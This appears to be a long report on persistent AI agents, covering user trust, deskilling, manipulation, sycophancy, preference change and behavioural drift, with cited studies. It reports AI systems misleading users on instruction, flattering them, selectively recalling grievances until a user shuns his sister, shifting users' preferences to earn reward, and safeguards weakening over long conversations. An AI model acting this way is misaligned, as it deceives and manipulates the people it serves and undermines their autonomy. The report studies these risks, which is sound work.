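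The fourth experiment compared a language model with human advisers. Among people who disagreed with their adviser in the first conversation, 83% of those advised by the model switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those advised by a human. They had not yet seen any track record for the adviser. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in language models and lose it when they see failures, so people may well trust a new agent more than the evidence justifies.

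People also took advice from a model they considered unreliable. In the first experiment, participants with the unhelpful model rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% still took its final piece of advice. They were unsure of their own answers, and the researchers estimate that about 40% of participants would have switched by chance, but 61% is well above that.

Participants also could not tell whether the model was making mistakes or misleading them on purpose. They rated the two explanations about equally likely, although the researchers had told the model to mislead them. The distinction matters for an agent that a company also uses to sell things. Helen can handle honest mistakes by checking more, but if the agent is steering her towards the company's products, she may want to get rid of it.

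### From five conversations to several months

The five conversations took place in a single sitting, and in the first experiment they lasted 1.2 minutes on average. Most participants were undergraduates with no money at stake. The model was also trying to persuade them, whereas an ordinary agent's errors are mostly accidental. Jones and colleagues accept that hundreds of interactions over months or years could have substantially different effects.

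Calibration could improve with time, because Helen will see far more than four results and she cares about them. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics experts came to trust an AI planning system over time while recognising its imperfections. This seems close to the informed trust that Lee and See had in mind.

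People don't seem to revise their opinion of an AI's reliability with every result they see. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each made 30 decisions with an AI's help, on grammar, travel and questions about images. After each decision, participants learned whether the AI had been right and rated how likely it was to be right in future. The rating stayed the same 67.3% of the time.

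When ratings changed, they changed by close to the amount predicted by a standard statistical rule for learning from evidence. They were also more likely to change after a surprising result. Biswas and colleagues caution that an unchanged rating may hide a small change of mind, or may only reflect rounding. If the pattern holds at home, Helen's opinion of her agent will probably stay the same through long runs of success and then shift noticeably after a failure, if she learns of it.

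The need for feedback is therefore probably the finding from the five conversations that applies best to months of use. A longer relationship gives people more chances to learn, but only about tasks whose results they eventually see.

### Where daily life gives no feedback

Some errors quickly become obvious. If the agent gets a train time wrong, Helen misses the train. But a mistake in her tax return might not surface for two years, and she may discover a bad choice of home insurance only when the roof leaks. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback can also be ambiguous, because a job application can fail for many reasons, and that some interpersonal and political questions never get a clear answer.

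An agent that acts for people can also make errors by leaving things out. If it treats an invitation as spam, or omits the best plumber from a list of three, nothing looks wrong to Helen. A log would help only if it included what the agent discarded. The agent could show her ten randomly chosen discarded emails a week, which would take a minute or two to read and give her feedback she would otherwise never get.

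People's own accounts of how carefully they check are unreliable. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, some participants said they verified everything a model produced but accepted its summaries uncritically. Perhaps they didn't think of a summary as something to verify. Checking one properly means reading the original, which they were hoping to avoid.

### Whether the skill wears away

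Feedback is also not much use before a mistake happens. To stop an error before it does damage, Helen has to recognise it, and she may get worse at that if the agent does the work for years. The most direct evidence on this comes from medicine.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres began routinely using an AI system that detects growths. According to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, the centres then randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it.

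The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Random assignment began only after the AI arrived, so the comparison between the two periods isn't randomised. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that an existing trend, a different mix of patients or the season might explain the fall in detection. The researchers told The Hospitalist that detection fell more in centres that had started with higher rates, and took this to show that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. We would also expect this pattern if those centres had happened to have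 an unusually good few months beforehand.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the procedures in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

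| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last, after adjustment for differences such as the patients' age. The sample was too small to rule out a modest loss, especially since three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 procedures or fewer in the final phase. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much.

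The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, doctors may keep their skill but become less vigilant while they expect help. The loss would then matter less to a hospital that planned to remove the AI than to a person who lives with an agent and expects its help every day.

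A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced, and that doctors who were already good at detection improved faster. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, called the result a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious because doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill.

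There is stronger evidence that AI can keep people from learning a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an experiment that Anthropic published in January 2026, Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 mostly junior software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant, then quizzed them. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill people need to check an AI's work. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that was not statistically significant.

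Developers who asked the assistant to explain things scored better than those who handed it the whole task. But the developers chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. The quiz also came straight after one short task, so the experiment shows slower learning in a single sitting and provides little evidence about skills that people already have.

There is less evidence on use over months. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times in six months. Daily AI use rose from 52.4% to 95.7%, while people's confidence that they could prove an answer correct fell on harder problems. On the hardest of four mathematical problems, 47.8% of answers were right, but belief that the solution was correct was 34.6 percentage points higher.

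The three surveys had 21, 36 and 23 participants. Some people left and others joined between surveys, and there was no comparison group, so the results can't show that using AI made anyone worse at checking. The fall in confidence might even be an improvement if people had overestimated themselves before. More broadly, De Jong points out that research on repeated use tends to examine whether people rely on AI appropriately, not whether they can still reason well without it.

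### Stated confidence, forced checks and practice

One remedy is for the agent to say how sure it is. Suppose it flagged one routine task a day as doubtful, and the flagged tasks contained half its routine errors. If Helen checked the flagged task and the two consequential tasks, she would make three checks a day and miss 2.7 errors a month, none of them consequential. That is less than half the number she would miss by checking ten tasks at random.

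This works only if the agent's doubts are accurate. De Jong cites research suggesting that language models tend not to express uncertainty, and that people may rely on them too much as a result. Biswas and colleagues cite a study in which showing an AI's confidence helped people calibrate their trust but did not guarantee better joint decisions. If Helen knows only that the agent is unsure about a dose, she still doesn't know what the dose should be. The warning should come with something she can check the dose against, such as a photograph of the prescription.

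Another approach makes people think before they accept an answer, for example by having them commit to their own answer first. According to de Jong, these methods reduce excessive reliance on average, but they are most helpful for people who enjoy effortful thinking. In one study, people engaged with the exercise when they felt able to work out the answer and otherwise tended to go along with the AI. This is a serious weakness, because people probably need the most protection on questions they can't answer themselves.

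Most of this evidence comes from single sessions. Over months, people may learn to click through the prompts, as they do with security warnings. De Jong also worries that people who reflect only when a system tells them to may lose the habit of reflecting unprompted. And if Helen's agent made her pause to reflect before all twenty tasks, she would probably switch to a competitor's agent within days.

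Forced checks should therefore be few and specific. Before a large payment, the agent could ask Helen to type in the last four digits of the account number from the builder's invoice, so that she has to look at the invoice. An evaluator could plant wrong account numbers in a test version and compare the share that people catch in the first week and in the twelfth. A sharp fall would mean that people are completing the check without comparing the numbers.

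The evidence for the third remedy, regular practice without the agent, is weak. The Polish doctors were still doing many colonoscopies without AI. If their detection did decline, mixing assisted and unassisted work was not enough to prevent it. A longer break might do more, but the Norwegian trial can't show this because it found no loss to recover from. A better test would randomly assign users to do one consequential task a week without the agent and, after six months, count how many planted errors they catch.

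People also don't need to keep up every skill they hand over. Helen can see that a hotel booking has the wrong date even if she has forgotten how to book a hotel. But if the agent writes to her lawyer in Portuguese and she has let her Portuguese lapse, she can't tell whether the letter says what she meant. It is worth practicing the skills she needs to check the agent's work and those she would need if the agent stopped working.

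These remedies all give Helen more to do, but the company could take on some of the work. It could hold large payments for a few hours so that she can cancel them, or have a separate system compare each pharmacy order with the prescription. Neither measure depends on her trust being well calibrated, which is a considerable advantage given how people behaved in the experiments.

### Decisions without a right answer

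Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to making calibrated trust the general aim. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail, with a storm coming. An AI tool correctly says that the left path is shorter and recommends it for that reason. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker was right to trust the tool about distance, but might have done better to wait, turn back or ask someone more experienced.

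Benk and Sokol draw on a distinction from decision theory between small-world problems, where the options and possible outcomes are known, and large-world problems, where some of them are unknown or unknowable and even the goals may be unclear. Calibration requires a correct answer to compare the AI's answer with, and it takes the options and goals as given. Benk and Sokol argue that it therefore suits small-world problems, and that researchers have overextended it to large-world ones. They would rather have people and AI work out together what is uncertain, what the goals are and how to decide.

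Most of what Helen's agent does is small-world, and calibration suits it well. But if she asks whether her mother should move into a care home, there is no accuracy rate for that question, and the agent's good record on pharmacy orders is no reason for her to defer to the agent. Before it recommends anything, the agent should ask what matters to her and her mother and raise alternatives such as a carer at home, and an evaluator could check whether it does.

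Even so, a large decision includes many small questions with right answers, such as what the home charges and whether it has a vacancy. If the agent gets those wrong, a thoughtful conversation about goals won't make up for the errors. Helen still needs calibrated trust in its answers to these questions.

The paper's title is also stronger than its argument. Benk and Sokol say they don't consider trust irrelevant, but are criticising its use as a general-purpose framework. They give good reasons to think calibration is insufficient, but no evidence that improving it makes anything worse. They also concede that judging a decision by its process is difficult, since most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success.

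Their most troubling point for a persistent agent is that calibration needs a stable standard, but an AI system can change the beliefs, preferences and goals of the person using it. If the agent had spent a year speaking warmly of care homes, Helen's satisfaction with the advice about her mother would prove little, just as people's approval of their own dependence proves little.

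## Influence on what a person believes and wants

An agent can't avoid influencing its user. If it describes three care homes, their order will affect which one the user visits first, and if it says nothing, the user will rely on the brochures. A rule that an agent must never change its user's mind would forbid most of what makes it useful. The requirement has to distinguish acceptable influence from unacceptable influence. This is harder over a year than in one conversation, because a small push repeated two hundred times may have an effect that no single message could.

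### Advice, persuasion and manipulation

Advice gives people information or a recommendation for a purpose they already have. Persuasion is broader, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines it as any influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. Rational persuasion is open about its goal, offers facts and reasons, and succeeds only if these hold up when the person examines them. Manipulation deliberately bypasses the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, is one form of manipulation. Coercion and nudging are different because they act on people's options, coercion by forcibly restricting them and nudging by rearranging them.

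Agreement is sycophantic only if it doesn't depend on whether the person is right, so a transcript full of agreement doesn't by itself show that the agent is sycophantic. Gradual preference change is an outcome that any of these methods might produce. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people's goals shift over months anyway, as they grow older and their circumstances change. If someone wants different things at the end of a year, the agent may not have caused the change.

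Joan is 62 and hates exercise. In January she asks her agent to get her to exercise. It explains what walking does for blood pressure, puts walks in her calendar and suggests going with a neighbour. By December she looks forward to the walks and gets restless when it rains. The agent has changed what she wants, but she asked it to, the reasons it gave were true, and she could have stopped it at any time.

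Suppose the agent had instead got Joan walking by exaggerating her risk of a stroke, nagging her every hour and sulking when she skipped a day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists continual nagging and threats to sulk or withdraw friendship among tactics that we could reasonably call manipulation. Joan would be just as fit, so in the terms that Akbulut and colleagues use, she would have suffered no outcome harm. She would still have suffered a process harm, because the agent undermined her ability to decide. By their account, the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, so it probably would not cover this case. A requirement for persistent agents should be stricter, because the methods that got Joan walking would work equally well for selling her a treadmill.

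In another version of the case, Joan never asked the agent to encourage her to walk. Her health insurer pays the agent's maker for each customer who takes up walking, and the agent tries to persuade her to walk using accurate facts. This still falls short of rational persuasion, because she doesn't know what the agent is trying to do or for whom.

### A sister and a café

Peter's agent never tells him anything false. He complains to it about his sister Anna, who borrowed money and is slow to repay it. When she forgets his birthday, the agent mentions the loan, and when she cancels lunch, it mentions both the loan and the birthday. Its memory also includes the week she spent looking after him when he had pneumonia, but the agent never brings this up because it never matches what he is complaining about. After a year, he stops calling her.

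No single message here looks manipulative, and the result could have happened without anyone intending it. If the company had built the agent to isolate Peter because lonely users talk more, that would plainly be manipulation. But an agent that only retrieves whatever fits his mood would produce the same year of conversations. One influential account treats manipulation as trickery, which means trying to make someone violate what the manipulator thinks are the norms of belief, desire or emotion. *Interpersonal Manipulation* argues that this account fails in the cases that matter most. The account is especially hard to apply to Peter's agent because it is unclear whose thoughts we should examine. It is more practical to examine what the agent selected and whether that gave Peter a fair picture of Anna.

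Counting an agent's manipulative phrases wouldn't be enough to measure its influence. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed public policy, money or health with a model that had a covert goal and, in some conditions, instructions to use manipulative techniques. How often the model used these techniques did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. The experiments tested single conversations, so they can't show what a year of selective reminders would do.

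Owen's agent agrees with everything he says. When he wants to put his redundancy money into a café, it calls the plan brave and well timed. A month later he has doubts, and it praises his caution. This hardly counts as persuasion, because the agent isn't steering him towards anything. But he could lose the money if he happens to sign the lease in a week when he feels confident, and he won't find out whether the agent's judgement was good until after the café has opened.

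### Three weeks with an AI that takes your side

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report five studies with 3,075 American adults. They treated sycophancy as actively affirming a user's views and reasoning, and compared two versions of GPT-4o, one instructed to affirm people and one neutral. Because language models tend to be sycophantic anyway, the neutral version drafted each reply and then removed any validating language.

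In the first study, 228 people rated the kinds of support they wanted. They valued emotional support and recognition of their strengths much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but wanted practical advice about equally from both. In the second, 391 people discussed a problem with one of the two versions. The sycophantic version got higher ratings for emotional support and recognition, the kinds of support people in the first study preferred to get from someone close to them, but not for practical advice.

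In the third study, 592 people discussed a problem with an AI and then imagined raising it with a confidant. Those who had talked to the sycophantic version expected to need slightly more effort to be understood (0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (0.26).

The fourth study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, and the rest had none. The conversations were about possibly unwise choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that the AI's approval could harm people.

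| Outcome over three weeks | Sycophantic AI compared with neutral AI |
|---|---|
| Preference for asking close friends and family for advice, over asking the AI | 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 |
| How much more understood people felt by other people than by the AI | 0.13 points against 0.56 |
| Time spent with other people | no significant difference |
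| Feeling understood by other people | no significant difference |
| Intellectual humility | no significant difference |

By the end, users of the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask the people closest to them. They saw as much of other people as the neutral group did but enjoyed it slightly less. Ibrahim and colleagues think that the AI's effortless understanding led people to judge their friends by a higher standard. In their analysis, the smaller gap in feeling understood accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction. The reverse is also possible, since disappointment with friends that month might have made people feel better understood by the AI. The satisfaction measure was also exploratory, and the 0.19-point difference was small.

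A further experiment with 1,099 people found that one conversation with a sycophantic AI didn't increase how much they blamed the person they had quarrelled with, or reduce their willingness to see the other side. This is only partly reassuring about Peter, because his agent does its damage by accumulating grievances. A single conversation can't test for that, and the AIs in the three-week study kept no memory between conversations.

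In the last study, 500 people talked briefly to the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found a similar preference. Its participants rated a strongly sycophantic AI at 4.47 out of 5 for respect and an objective one at 3.66. These people may not have realised they were choosing flattery. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research in which users were unlikely to notice sycophancy.

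An AI can change what people want from it without flattering them. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had details from a questionnaire, and a third had no personal information. With all three, people came to feel closer to the model and more willing to take its advice. They also became more accepting of chatbots as friends and as somewhere to share intimate information. Personalisation explained little of these changes, but the study had no group without AI, so we can't be sure how much the conversations caused them.

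### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

In those experiments, the researchers set the topics and the AI's behaviour. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations in which people chose both, using 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Anthropic employs two of the paper's researchers, so the company was partly studying its own product.

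They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. Values here are principles that guide a person across many situations, as opposed to passing preferences. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could distort the person's beliefs by describing a forest full of endangered species as degraded scrubland. It could also distort their value judgement by pressing them into the view that economic needs should come first, or their action by drafting a public comment that doesn't express their views.

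A transcript rarely shows a person's deeper values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to it. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is a fairly lenient test, because a classifier could pass while often confusing mild with moderate. The approximate rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the research.

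| What the AI could distort | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The person systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The person hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

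These rates are per conversation. If severe distortion of beliefs were spread evenly, someone who had one conversation a day would have about a one in four chance of encountering it within a year. It almost certainly isn't, and some of it comes from people with delusions, whose conversations raise separate problems. Rates also vary greatly by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

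The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as a person acting on a false belief or regretting a message the AI had drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, of distorted actions in 0.018%, and of distorted value judgements in none. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may not tell it.

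Sharma and colleagues also examined user ratings in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that people had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average in conversations with signs that people had gone on to make judgements or take actions against their own values, partly because expressing regret counted as one of those signs. But people who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them still gave better ratings than average.

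Anthropic stresses that these users were not passive victims of manipulation. They asked "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?" and usually accepted the answer. The transcripts are consistent with this account, though it may sound like a company shifting the blame, so a rule that only prohibited manipulation would miss most of these cases. The remedy does not have to be a ban on deferring to an AI. Sharma and colleagues accept that people can defer to someone else's judgement without being disempowered, as patients often do with a doctor.

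### When the agent changes the preferences that judge it

Ratings are also a poor guide because an agent can alter the preferences behind them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her get healthier and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. It isn't obvious which request it should follow. Suppose the assistant had learned that soothing her worries about health made her more satisfied than encouraging her to eat well. She would end up content with her diet and with the assistant, but the Alice who made the first request might be horrified.

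The usual mathematical model of an AI agent has it choose actions that maximise a total reward, with one fixed function setting the reward for each action. Carroll and colleagues let the function depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and which the agent's actions can change. In a simplified version, a person in state θ gives action *a* the reward R(θ, *a*). Over H steps, there are three obvious ways to judge what the agent did:

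- by the person's earlier preferences, adding up R(θ₀, *a*ₜ), where θ₀ is their state at the start
- by their current preferences, adding up R(θₜ, *a*ₜ), where θₜ is their state at each step
- by their later preferences, adding up R(θ_H, *a*ₜ), where θ_H is their state at the end

In the paper's main example, Bob starts out with no interest in conspiracy theories and rates being shown one at −100. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates being shown one at +100. The total is 0 by all three standards if the agent leaves him alone, but the standards give different totals if it shows him conspiracy theories for three steps.

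| Preferences used to judge | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total | Compared with leaving him alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 | Worse |
| Current | −100 | +100 | +100 | +100 | Better |
| Later | +100 | +100 | +100 | +300 | Better |

An agent that maximises Bob's current satisfaction will therefore convert him whenever it has at least three steps in which to benefit. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases where a person has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first after leaving it. An agent that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the person would, on average, give higher rewards afterwards than the agent could ever earn without it. A persistent agent could have years in which to benefit. Making the agent plan only one step ahead doesn't reliably prevent bad influence, because some of it, such as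 clickbait, earns reward immediately.

Judging the influence by Bob's earlier preferences seems right. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can describe a case where the influence looks desirable. Suppose Joan rates a morning walk at −100 in January and +100 once she has acquired the taste. Her table is identical to Bob's, yet her earlier preferences seem the wrong standard. She differs from Bob because she disliked walking but wanted to become someone who liked it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express such preferences about preferences only indirectly.

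Relying on earlier preferences has other drawbacks. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the agent arrives, following his earlier preferences means keeping him one. Another character, Derek, longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An agent that followed his original ambition would push him to become a poet and remain one, however miserable he was.

The paper compares eight standards. One uses the preferences a person would have developed without the AI, and another uses whichever preferences the designer considers correct. Each of the eight either allows objectionable influence in some cases or is so cautious that the agent may be unable to help. The safest permits a course of action only if every version of the person that could come about likes it at least as much as having the agent do nothing. That protects Bob, but with the same numbers it would forbid Joan's walks. Carroll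 and colleagues still think acceptable trade-offs are possible, since people help one another without a theory that settles such cases.

### Whether informed approval settles the matter

Perhaps the agent could just ask the person whether they approve of how it has influenced them. In December, Joan can look back over everything it did and say that she is glad. The argument for accepting her answer is that how her life goes is mainly for her to decide, and she approves knowing what the agent did and how it changed her, so nobody else seems to have good grounds to call the influence wrong. This test handles some of the bad cases well. Joan might well stop approving if she discovered that the agent had exaggerated her risk of a stroke. Peter might be shocked by a record showing that it had mentioned the loan forty times and never mentioned the pneumonia.

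But if he now believes that Anna has always used him, he may decide that the agent was right to leave out the pneumonia, reasoning that she only came to look good in front of their mother. The agent has shaped the judgement he uses to assess it. Bob the conspiracy theorist would approve of his own conversion for the same reason.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that knowing about an influence gives people limited protection from it. In the experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic AI. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the AI might agree with them even when they were wrong. These people trusted the AI less and considered it less objective, but the warning did not reliably make them less sure that they were in the right, or more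 willing to apologise or make amends. The estimates do not rule out a small benefit, and a general banner is much weaker than a record of what an agent did to a particular user.

The objection goes too far if it dismisses every approval that the agent helped to cause. Parents, teachers and friends shape what we want, and we don't usually discount a woman's love of music because her father taught her the piano. Similarly, the agent's part in producing Joan's approval isn't enough reason to discount it. Something else has to be wrong, such as the agent having bypassed the person's reasoning or cut them off from anyone who might disagree with the agent. Joan can still learn from her neighbour, her doctor or how her knees feel if the walking is a mistake, but Peter has stopped speaking to the person best placed to contradict what the agent says about Anna.

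The answer also depends on how somebody asks. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), people preferred a model's original replies when asked only for their immediate preference. When asked to consider self-discovery as well, they chose replies from a retrained model more often, though not significantly more than half the time. So, as with dependence, it would help to ask people at the outset which changes in themselves they would welcome and which they would hate, and to ask again a year later. If Joan approves in both January and December, there is little left to worry about. If Peter would have been appalled in January, he has good reason to talk to somebody who knows both him and his relative before he decides. He may still be right, because people sometimes have good reason to break with a relative.

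### The charge of paternalism

Suppose Peter does all this and still says that he is better off without Anna. A company or regulator would be presumptuous to tell him that his approval doesn't count, because she may really have been using him for years. It would be worse for the agent to try to reconcile them by slipping happy memories into conversation, because that would be manipulating him in the other direction. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI that substitutes its own value judgements for a user's, however well-intentioned, risks disempowering that user.

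This objection is much weaker if the requirement restricts only the agent, not the person. Peter can still stop ringing Anna, delete her number and have the agent block her calls, but the agent can't campaign to turn him against her. Limiting how a company's product may influence people doesn't overrule their decisions, much as a ban on misleading advertisements doesn't stop anyone from buying what they advertise.

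This doesn't fully answer the charge of paternalism, because some people want a one-sided agent. On the night of a break-up, a person may reasonably want to hear that they deserved better, and a friend would probably say so. Denying this to an adult who asks for it would be paternalistic. An agent could take their side for the evening if they ask, provided that it doesn't say anything it has reason to think false and doesn't store that evening's judgments of the former partner as facts.

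Joan's case raises the question of how far a person's earlier instructions should bind them later. In January she told the agent not to let her off, and in July she tells it to leave her alone. The agent should remind her once of what she asked for in January, then follow her July instruction. If she wants more resistance, she can choose a delay in advance, such as one day before any instruction to stop takes effect.

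### What to require of an agent

An agent should have no hidden aims for its user. The plain-language list of what the agent may do unasked could also include anything it is trying to change about the person, and who set that aim. Joan's list would show that she had asked for help to exercise more. If her insurer was paying, the list would have to show that too. She should be able to remove the aim as easily as she can mute the agent.

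To test for sycophancy, an evaluator can describe a quarrel to two fresh copies of the agent, once as Peter and once as Anna, using the same facts. If each copy sides with whoever is talking to it, the agent fails. Testing for Peter's problem takes longer, because the bias appears only as the memory fills up. The evaluator could give the agent twenty kind facts and twenty unkind ones about a sister, complain about her in sessions over several weeks, and then ask for a fair summary of the relationship. The agent needn't defend her at every complaint, which would be tiresome and would soon make it seem to have its own agenda. But if the summary leaves out nearly all the kind facts, the agent's memory has become biased against her.

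The agent should take the most care when a person is about to act. If Peter asks for a message telling Anna not to contact him again, the agent should write it, because the decision is his. Before he sends it, the agent should ask whether the wording is what he wants and remind him that Anna spent a week looking after him.

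## Stable behaviour over months of use

Drift is a gradual change in an agent's behaviour as conversation and memory accumulate. Peter's agent drifted when it came to give a one-sided picture of his sister, although nobody had changed the model or its settings. Drift differs from personalisation, which the user has asked for or would at least recognise and accept. If Joan tells her agent to stop using exclamation marks and it stops, it hasn't drifted. Drift also differs from a model update, in which the company replaces or retrains the model, usually for many users at once.

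To tell whether an update or the user's history changed an agent's behaviour, an evaluator could send the same requests every month to two copies of the agent, one with the history and one without. If both copies change at the same time, the likely cause is an update. If only the copy with the history changes, the history is probably the cause, and the evaluator then has to find out whether the user wanted the change. The comparison isn't perfect, because an update can also alter how a model uses old conversations.

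### How drift builds up

Suppose Nadia hears banging from the flat upstairs and tells her agent that the neighbours are trying to drive her out. The agent says it might be the pipes. She complains that it isn't listening, so it apologises and says how frightening it must be to have neighbours like that.

The apology affects what the agent says next. A language model produces each reply by predicting text that fits its context window, which holds the conversation and any other material it can draw on at that moment. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) explain in *“AI Psychosis” in Context* that the longer a conversation runs in one direction, the more strongly it shapes later replies, sometimes enough to override patterns from training. Nadia's agent has already half accepted her theory in the conversation, so another reply that accepts it fits better than one that returns to the pipes.

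Starting a new conversation would remove that transcript, but a persistent agent carries some of it forward. A typical memory system extracts short statements from a conversation, stores them, and adds the relevant ones to the context window when the user makes a new request. If it stores "the upstairs neighbours harass Nadia with noise", it has recorded her suspicion as a fact and left out the pipes. When she asks for help with sleeping the next week, the agent brings up the neighbours, and the system stores another memory about them. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026) examines this cycle, in which repeated retrieval and rewriting can turn one remark into several entries.

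Nadia reinforces both processes by thanking the agent when it takes her side and arguing when it doesn't, because these responses also enter the record. This can happen without any change to the model itself. Nadia may be right about the neighbours, but the agent has become more confident that she is without any new evidence about the noise.

### Safeguards in long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". For example, ChatGPT might correctly mention a suicide hotline when someone first expresses suicidal intent, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many messages over a long period.

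Edwards (2025) reported in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* that the statement followed news of a lawsuit by Matt and Maria Raine, whose son Adam died by suicide that April, aged 16, after extensive interactions with ChatGPT. His parents allege that the chatbot contributed to his death. His father told a US Senate hearing in September 2025 that ChatGPT had started as a homework helper and gradually become his son's confidant. OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November. The allegations and testimony can't establish what part the length of the conversations played, but they describe the kind of gradual change OpenAI had acknowledged was possible.

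Nicholls and colleagues directly tested the effect of conversation length. A researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with an early version of GPT-5. The team then sent five other models messages such as a proposal to stop taking psychiatric medication, preceded by none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it. Human raters scored the replies for risk and safety from 0 to 3.

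GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. It denied being conscious when it had no history, but called itself "an emergent mind" when it had the full history. Gemini 3 Pro's risk score rose from 0.90 to 2.08, and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 1.65 even with no history. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant had low risk scores throughout, averaging 0.26 and 0.12, and became more protective as the history grew. GPT-5.2's safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71 after 50 turns. It treated earlier messages from the user, Lee, as signs that he was unwell, and apologised for not redirecting him sooner.

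A long history therefore doesn't have to weaken safeguards. But the experiment used a single history and usually collected only one reply from each model to each message, and someone could get through 116 turns in an evening rather than months. The models also continued a conversation that another model had helped to derail, so the results don't show whether the safer models would have let it get that far.

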